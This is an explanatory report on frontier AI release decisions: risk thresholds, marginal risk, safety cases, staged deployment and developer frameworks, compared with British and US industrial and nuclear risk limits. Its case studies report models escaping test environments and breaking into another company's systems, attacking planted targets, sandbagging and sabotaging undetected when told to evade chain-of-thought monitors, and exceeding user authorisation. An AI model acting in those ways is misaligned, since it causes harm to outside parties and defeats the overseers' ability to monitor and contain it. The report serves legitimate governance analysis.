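# How Much Risk Is Acceptable Before an AI System Is Released

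## What it means to accept a risk before release

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, test each new model before releasing it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, and for signs that the model might act against its instructions. Testing cannot reduce the chance of serious harm to zero, so a decision to release a model is also a decision to accept some risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies make this decision whether or not they have said how much risk they are willing to take.

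Nobody has settled how much risk is acceptable. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK House of Commons, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Part of the trouble is that people who argue about "safe enough" often mean different things by it.

### Likelihood and severity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, which some writers use as their definition of risk. For example, *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. A single number is convenient, but it can be the same for a likely, minor harm and an unlikely, severe one, and most people care about the difference.

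Two hypothetical AI systems have the same expected death toll this year. One is a medical chatbot whose mistakes kill about 100 people a year, one at a time. The other is a biology model that will almost certainly kill nobody this year, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. A million divided by 10,000 is 100.

Even so, there are reasons to treat the two systems differently. The chatbot's mistakes leave a record, so the developer can find the fault and a regulator can check whether 100 was the right figure. The biology model leaves no such record. If its true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 in any year, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that a decade passes without a disaster. A million deaths in one event would also overwhelm hospitals and governments, as scattered deaths do not.

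Some regulators write this aversion into their rules. In the Dutch nuclear industry, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, the limit on an accident's probability falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely. If a rule of this form were set so that the chatbot was just acceptable, it would allow the epidemic a probability of one in ten billion a year, and the biology model would exceed that limit by a factor of a million. One can object that every death should count equally, and that a society which spends heavily on preventing rare disasters may let more people die in ordinary accidents. Better estimates will not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

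### What remains and what a release adds

Engineers distinguish the risk a system poses without safeguards from the residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place. If a model could explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and a filter blocks nearly all requests for that information, the residual risk comes from the requests that get through. Releasing the model means accepting this residual risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for instance, assigns an internal advisory group to assess it before the company's leaders decide.

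Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it, given other models and tools. A new model that writes fraudulent emails no better than a dozen free ones adds little marginal risk of fraud, however much fraud there already is. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task because an AI system helps. If 2 in 100 novices could finish a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 5 in 100 could with the model, the uplift is three percentage points. Estimating marginal risk also requires knowing how many people will try and how much harm results when they succeed.

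Marginal risk is a sensible idea, but it depends on the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline can change whether a release seems acceptable. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a major attack by a tenth of a percentage point over the previous model, each increase looks negligible, but together they add a full percentage point. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a developer that includes its rivals' expected releases in the baseline can use their recklessness to justify its own.

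Koessler and colleagues want the increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because percentages can also mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For some dangers, comparison with a baseline barely applies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk in a world without language models as its baseline, and notes that scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no such baseline.

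### Thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. For example, a government might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing a billion dollars by more than one in 10,000.

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers mostly use capability thresholds because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people would misuse that ability, how competent they are and how well society would defend itself.

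Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can work together. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies start from a risk threshold, trace how a model could lead to harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. Because they think current risk estimates are unreliable, they propose that companies rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model.

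A capability threshold alone marks when to worry, but not how much risk is tolerable afterwards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under this policy, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, so release depends on what counts as sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy a score of 0% for setting a risk tolerance with numbers for both severity and probability.

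### Evidence, and who must supply it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its coding assistant is safe for office workers because it could not do any of the serious hacking it was tested on and because the company monitors for attempted misuse, and support each step with test results. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous for AI is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can create a false sense of safety because it covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

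The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, and therefore who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests are inconclusive about whether a model can help criminals break into banks. The developer can't release the model if it must first show that the model is safe, but it can release the same model if a regulator must show danger before stepping in.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts the claim. Evidence that makes it 90% likely that a model's filter will hold meets a standard of "more likely than not" but falls well short of a 99% standard. The burden and standard of proof have to be set together, because even a burden that sounds heavy requires little if the standard is low. Under its November 2026 policy, OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*,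 an article in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026). That puts the burden on whoever wants to proceed, though OpenAI also judges whether the evidence is strong enough.

### The stages of release

"Release" sounds like one event, but a model usually reaches people in steps.

Accepting a risk before release begins with internal use, when the company's own staff use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage between research and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code, and OpenAI describes the step as a major change in risk. Outsiders hear little about internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that its governance "appears absent", and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers owe policymakers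 and the public evidence that such use is safe enough. Some company rules now partly cover it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies to models in external use and, in some cases, to internal ones.

An AI model can cause harm outside the company that built it even before it is released. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company.

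The next stage is access for selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had grown so much. Instead, it gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The company also limited later models in the line, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, to small groups of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page.

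With general access, anyone can sign up. The number of users jumps, and some will try to use the model to cause harm. But the model still runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten the filters or withdraw the model.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, removes that last protection. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's knowledge, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also train the model further, which can weaken its safety protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises this danger in discussing the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The framework accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only matches what is already cheap and easy to get, but it calls for the most intensive testing before the release of weights that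 go beyond the best closed models.

As a model is released more widely, both the risk and the amount of risk a reasonable person would accept can change. The risk grows because the same model is more dangerous in a million hands than in fifty. How much risk is acceptable depends mainly on whether a mistake can be undone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can exercise it beforehand. Koessler and colleagues likewise favour a larger margin of safety for harms that are more consequential and harder to reverse. So someone who would accept an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster from a hosted model, knowing the estimate might be ten times too low, could reasonably demand 1 in a million for published weights, because with the hosted model there is at least a chance to react to the first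 warning.

Wider access lets more people benefit from a model, which is a reason to tolerate more risk. Narrow access can even reduce danger if the chosen customers use the model to fix security weaknesses before attackers find them. Consent also matters, because a release can harm bystanders who, unlike customers with a contract, never agreed to anything, such as people whose hospital loses its computers in a cyberattack.

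### Three questions and five views

Arguments about release often mix up three questions: how much risk is too much, who decides, and who must prove what. Answering one does not settle the others. Two people can agree that a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is tolerable and still disagree about whether the developer may judge whether its own model meets that limit. Even if they agree that a public agency should judge, they can disagree about what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

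Checking a system's risks is also different from deciding whether to release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that independent evaluators today can examine a system and warn about it but cannot stop its release. According to Rough, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. Such tests do not amount to a release gate, a point that a system may pass only after a named person or body has approved it.

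People disagree about how to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release. Some think developers should judge the risk by their own safety frameworks, because they know their systems best. Others think society should set numerical limits on risk, as it does for aircraft and nuclear plants. A third view, associated with Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, is that companies should have to prove their systems do no harm. Others want an outside body to approve each release, and some think any risk must be weighed against the benefits of release and the drawbacks of delay.

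These approaches mostly answer different questions, so they can be combined. Numerical limits and weighing benefits are about how much risk is too much. Self-judgement and outside approval are about who decides, and Kak's demand is chiefly about who must prove what. A legislature could weigh the benefits of AI when it chooses a numerical limit, which is when Koessler and colleagues think benefits should be considered. The developer could use its own framework to reduce the risk below the limit, then write a safety case to prove that it has. An outside body could read the safety case and refuse the release if the proof is too weak.

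Some rules for accepting risk cannot be combined. A developer cannot have the final say over a release if an outside body can refuse it. A "no harm" rule that requires zero probability of harm is incompatible with any numerical limit above zero, and with accepting a remaining risk because the benefits outweigh it. If "no harm" instead means strong evidence that harm is very unlikely, someone still has to specify how unlikely it must be.

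## The view that developers should judge by their own frameworks

The company that builds a frontier model usually decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release. The case for leaving this decision to developers is based on what they know and how quickly they can act, not on their being unusually responsible.

A developer can see the training run, the model's written reasoning and how its own staff use the model. Outsiders see these only if the company shows them. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the new model was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. No outside tester could have built that simulation without the company's records.

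Developers can also replace a test as soon as it stops being useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. If a law had named ExploitBench as the official test, the regulator would still be using it, even though a model might pass by having memorized the answers.

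Developers can revise whole frameworks faster than legislatures revise statutes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the company's fifth version in under five months.

The companies also had frameworks before the law required them. Anthropic's first policy dates from September 2023, and such frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

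Even so, Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. On this view, companies rely on their own frameworks only until such third parties exist.

### How a framework leads to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its own policy on severe risks, and its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. Although the policies differ, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features they share, such as testing designed not to underestimate a model's capabilities and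 conditions for halting development.

A company begins by choosing which dangers to cover. OpenAI lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework. It counts a harm as severe if, for instance, a single incident kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. Anthropic sets thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and the automation of research.

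It matters which dangers a developer sets thresholds for, because a danger without a threshold can't stop a release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may suit this danger better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but OpenAI will then learn about the risk mostly after it has released the system.

Next, the company writes threat scenarios, which describe who would cause the harm, what resources they would have, and where the model would help. Anthropic's scenario for known weapons involves people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its scenario for new weapons involves a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs but, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Testers need this detail because an explanation that would greatly improve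 a student's chances might add nothing to what the PhD team already knows.

The company derives its capability thresholds from the scenarios, and some of the thresholds are quite precise. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the change. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (nine times nine), not an 18-fold one.

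Other thresholds leave more to judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI does not define "many". A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

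Then the company tests the model. OpenAI starts with automated tests. A low score can help show that the model has not reached a threshold, and if the score is high, experts study the model more closely. OpenAI treats the results of any round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. When it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes assumed that the model has.

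If the model has crossed a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards for known weapons include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic also exempts vetted users from some of this screening, pays outsiders to find ways around it, and guards the model's weights against theft.

The developer then has to judge the residual risk without a numerical threshold. OpenAI deploys a model if the risk falls within "acceptable levels" after allowing for a safety margin. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might later undermine that conclusion. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry have a "strong argument" that the model will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It has also committed to explaining whether the benefits justify the risks in the Risk Reports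 it publishes every three to six months.

OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define how bad an outcome has to be before its framework covers it, but they do not limit how likely that outcome can be. The framework covers both a model with a one in a million chance of causing such an outcome and a model with a one in ten chance, and OpenAI has not stated where between them the risk stops being acceptable. The company does estimate probabilities for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so it could compare them with a limit if it published one.

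Anthropic's "strong argument" is also less binding than it sounds. It is part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them on its own. For known weapons, the company promises to keep its safeguards at least as robust as they are now. Because this promise covers particular precautions, Anthropic could keep it even as the risk rose.

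The Preparedness Framework gives final sign-off to OpenAI's top management, which acts on the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group. A committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their argument relies heavily on marginal risk, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. Anthropic must seek outside review in some cases, but the reviewers publish an opinion and cannot block the decision.

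| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm must be | Number: for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Mostly words: for example, "existential threats" |
| How capable the model must be | Words: for example, attacks on "many" hardened systems | Words for weapons; partly numbers for automated research |
| How low the residual risk must be | Words: "acceptable levels", "sufficiently minimized" | Words: a "strong argument"; risks "justified by corresponding benefits" |
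| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

There is a reasonable case for defining acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic writes that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. A number chosen today might rest on a poor estimate, and a company might feel bound by it after better evidence arrived. But when the standard is in words, two careful people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized", and the framework provides no way to settle the disagreement. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

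### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to partners working on defensive cybersecurity is hard to trace to any rule in its framework. The partners' task suggests that the main worry was hacking, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about hacking, even in the version that took effect three months after the decision. A company that did only what those thresholds required could have put a very capable hacking model on general sale.

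Anthropic reserves the right to withhold models in circumstances its policy does not cover. Defenders of self-judgement can fairly argue that companies need this discretion, because no list of dangers will be complete and a company that understands its model can respond to a danger nobody listed. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for safety, but it is weaker evidence for the framework, because the same discretion would have allowed Anthropic to release the model.

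### GPT-6 Astra

A written threshold did affect the decision on GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it delayed parts of its development and release while it gathered evidence. Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

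Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could still release Astra if safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The company considered two ways the model could cause serious harm: criminals might use it, or it might attack something without authorisation.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse criminals more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

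Whether 8.5% is low enough depends on the other safeguards. An attacker who makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an account that keeps trying is easier to spot. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors for abuse afterward and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk. The refusal rate alone is a poor guide to the residual risk, and OpenAI did not give a figure for all the safeguards combined.

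The company also restricted access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and more defenders were to get access through the Daybreak Blue programme. Selected organisations got the rest of the model, and paying customers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, linked this more cautious launch to the July incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face.

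That incident also shaped OpenAI's test for unauthorised actions, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and planted tempting targets nearby, so a model could either try to solve the task honestly or break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's figure as 48% for what appears to be the same test, but also reports zero for Astra. According to the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, also tested Astra's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

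However, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI called the trend serious, but stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

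Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, but harder to catch if it did misbehave. The Frontier Governance Framework offers little help in deciding how much improvement in one should make up for a decline in the other. Its middle tier for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably evade detection", but OpenAI labels most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The company weighed the evidence as a whole and released the model on 3 September. The restrictions and test results made that decision defensible. But someone who thought the loss of monitorability should have delayed the release could not have shown that OpenAI broke its own rules.

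### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026), meaning that it was too inclined to do things its users had not authorised.

OpenAI probably had some kind of internal pass mark before the model failed to reach it, and its public documents contain parts of one. In *Path to Astra*, published four weeks before the decision, the company called for "a very high standard for alignment" in models with Astra's hacking abilities. It also said it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the July incident. Its *Safety overview* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

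None of those documents gives the pass mark, however, and neither does the Frontier Governance Framework. Its loss-of-control tiers describe what a model is able to do, such as deceive its overseers, but GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was what it tended to do. A written pass mark might have required, for example, that a model exceed its authorisation in fewer than one in 10,000 test tasks, with no serious cases. OpenAI may have had a rule like that in private, or its leaders may have looked at the results and found them disappointing; its public explanation is consistent with both.

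Still, the decision is the best piece of evidence for the developers' view. The company held back a flagship model and gave a safety reason that reflected badly on it, which counts against the common suspicion that a company judging its own product will always find the risk acceptable. It also acted on a kind of misbehaviour for which its framework had no settled threshold, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

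The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra raises an uncomfortable question about the models already on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra might have stayed within its authorisation less reliably than GPT-6 Astra, in which case the decision was straightforward. Or OpenAI might have raised its standard after releasing GPT-6 Astra, in which case that model, which customers were using at the time, might not have met the new standard either. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing its pass mark and both models' scores.

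OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after holding back its predecessor, GPT-6.1. It rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings measure what a model can do, and by that measure GPT-6.2 was plainly dangerous too, so they do not explain why OpenAI released it but not GPT-6.1.

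The day after the release, OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That suggests that the company used the seven weeks to fix the problem. GPT-6.2 seems to stay within its authorisation more reliably, but the ratings and the company's account of the delay do not show how much more reliably, or that OpenAI held GPT-6.2 to the same standards.

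### Harm before release

All of these decisions were about whether to release a model to customers. A critic can object that deciding at release may be too late, since a model can do damage while the company is still testing it.

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 is the clearest case. It happened during an internal test of hacking ability, in which OpenAI's models also compromised part of its own research systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that the research model mainly responsible was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI had no plans to release it. Even a strict release decision would therefore never have considered that model.

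OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, and concluded that they would have. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards in July, but used them to protect the outside world only from its customers' use of AI, not from its own. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model at that level. The rule therefore never applied to the research model that attacked another company.

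Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In October the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". In November California sued OpenAI over what the state counted as at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

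OpenAI accepted much of the objection. It called the July incident a "warning shot", paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements. In late September it went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. This would move the safety argument from the end of development to the middle, when the model is still changing.

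OpenAI replied more fully on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and the board's safety committee oversees the process.

OpenAI uses different safeguards at each stage because its confidence in the model varies. During research, it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it when it does not. Some of these tests replay records of earlier work in Codex. Before public release, OpenAI runs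 more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews alerts the model set off during staff use.

Releasing a model in stages lets OpenAI watch it do real work before considering a public release, instead of relying only on artificial tests.

The research stage is still the hard part, because a model has to run before anyone can test it. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

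OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That would have made little difference in September if most of the delay came from people deciding what to do. The more important change is that the system now pauses the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. According to eWeek, the added monitoring uses about 20% more computing during development.

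*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes adding a fixed delay. A company would register each new version of a powerful model with an auditor, then wait before using it for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. This would keep the company from rushing a model into staff use under commercial pressure. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a safety test. Before safety testing, a developer needs to show that its test environment can contain the model, even though it doesn't yet know exactly how capable the model is.

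## The view that society should set numerical limits on risk

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if one incident kills more than 50 people, but it has not said what probability of such an incident is acceptable. Regulators of other dangerous industries have set such limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, classed the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major chemical site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

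Some people think governments should set numerical limits on the risk from frontier AI, and that developers should have to keep their models' risk below those limits whatever their own frameworks allow. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for such limits.

One argument for numerical limits on risk is that they apply to the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold applies to something that might lead to harm, and a company can choose the wrong capability or leave one out. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when the company held back Claude Mythos Preview. A limit on the probability of any single incident causing $1 billion in losses would still have applied to that model.

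A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for companies to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable, which they have a strong incentive to do. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI raised its standard between releasing GPT-6 Astra and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would notice if a government changed a published limit.

Numerical limits also make it possible to compare dangers. If a company's threshold for biology allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of a thousand deaths, and its threshold for hacking allows a 1 in 100 chance of the same loss, the company is probably spending its safety budget in the wrong place. Thresholds based on what an AI system can do don't reveal this mismatch. Finally, a limit on harm lets companies choose the cheapest way to meet it, so a regulator doesn't have to write today's safeguards into law.

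These are good arguments for having a number, but they don't help anyone choose one. The older industries chose their limits in quite different ways, and they apply them less strictly than people often assume when comparing those industries with AI.

### Workplaces and chemical plants

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and regulators usually ask for little further action. In the middle band, people tolerate a risk in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, on the understanding that someone has assessed it properly and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

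The boundary between a tolerable and an unacceptable individual risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk is 1 in a million a year for both groups.

The workers' limit comes from an earlier document on nuclear power stations. HSE first issued it in 1988 on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed reactor. The consultancy Risktec explains that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was roughly the risk that high-risk groups already faced. HSE then judged that the public's limit should be ten times stricter. It defended 1 in a million by comparing it with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million raises that risk by one part in 10,000.

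The limit for accidents killing 50 or more people has a more political origin. In the years before HSE adopted it, Parliament discussed reports on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a major accident could have killed many residents. After improvements to the sites, ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable, and HSE based its limit on that decision. The figure of 1 in 5,000 therefore reflects what one government was willing to accept in one place. That gives it some democratic authority, which a figure chosen by a company lacks, but it is no more scientific than the ministers' judgement.

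HSE's limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, which was less than a twentieth of the limit even though construction is a fairly dangerous industry. HSE calls its criteria "merely guidelines" and sometimes acts when a risk is well within them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that sell adventure activities, although the historical death rate was low. The public expected a very high standard of care for children, which average death rates did not capture.

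### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the limit, and most of the pressure on them comes from this rule. HSE's guidance to inspectors explains that the key case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

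The British rule is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million for such comparisons. Suppose a safety device would prevent half a death on average over its lifetime, a benefit worth £500,000. A company that weighed costs against benefits would reject the device if it cost £600,000. Under the British rule it would almost certainly have to buy it, because £600,000 is more than the benefit but not grossly more. If the device cost £50 million, the company could refuse. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, though it gives cost less weight as the risk rises. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call the rule vague and say it can stifle innovation.

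If a government applied the British rule to AI, a small developer could not skip a precaution because it lacked the money, since HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford one. HSE also warns that a practice may fall short even if the whole industry follows it, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that its rivals are no more careful. It would also have to keep looking for ways to reduce risk after reaching an "acceptable" level. For example, OpenAI's extra monitoring during development uses about 20% more computing. A developer without such monitoring would have to add it unless it could show that the cost was grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

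Inspectors rarely do this calculation themselves. For everyday hazards, they compare what an employer does with established good practice, such as fitting a guard to a machine, because whoever wrote the guidance has already weighed the risks and costs. There is much less established practice for frontier AI.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took longer to settle on its numbers. Its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces the debate to 1967, when F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that the chance of a serious reactor accident should be less than 1 in a million per year. In 1976 the NRC's advisory committee proposed the same number, but for an accident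 about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave the work some urgency. The advisory committee produced trial goals in 1980, and industry followed with rival proposals. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested capping an individual's risk of death at 1 in 10,000 a year, about the risk people accept in everyday life. He also suggested a design target 10,000 times lower, to leave room for error. The NRC held two workshops, published a draft, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted its final policy in 1986.

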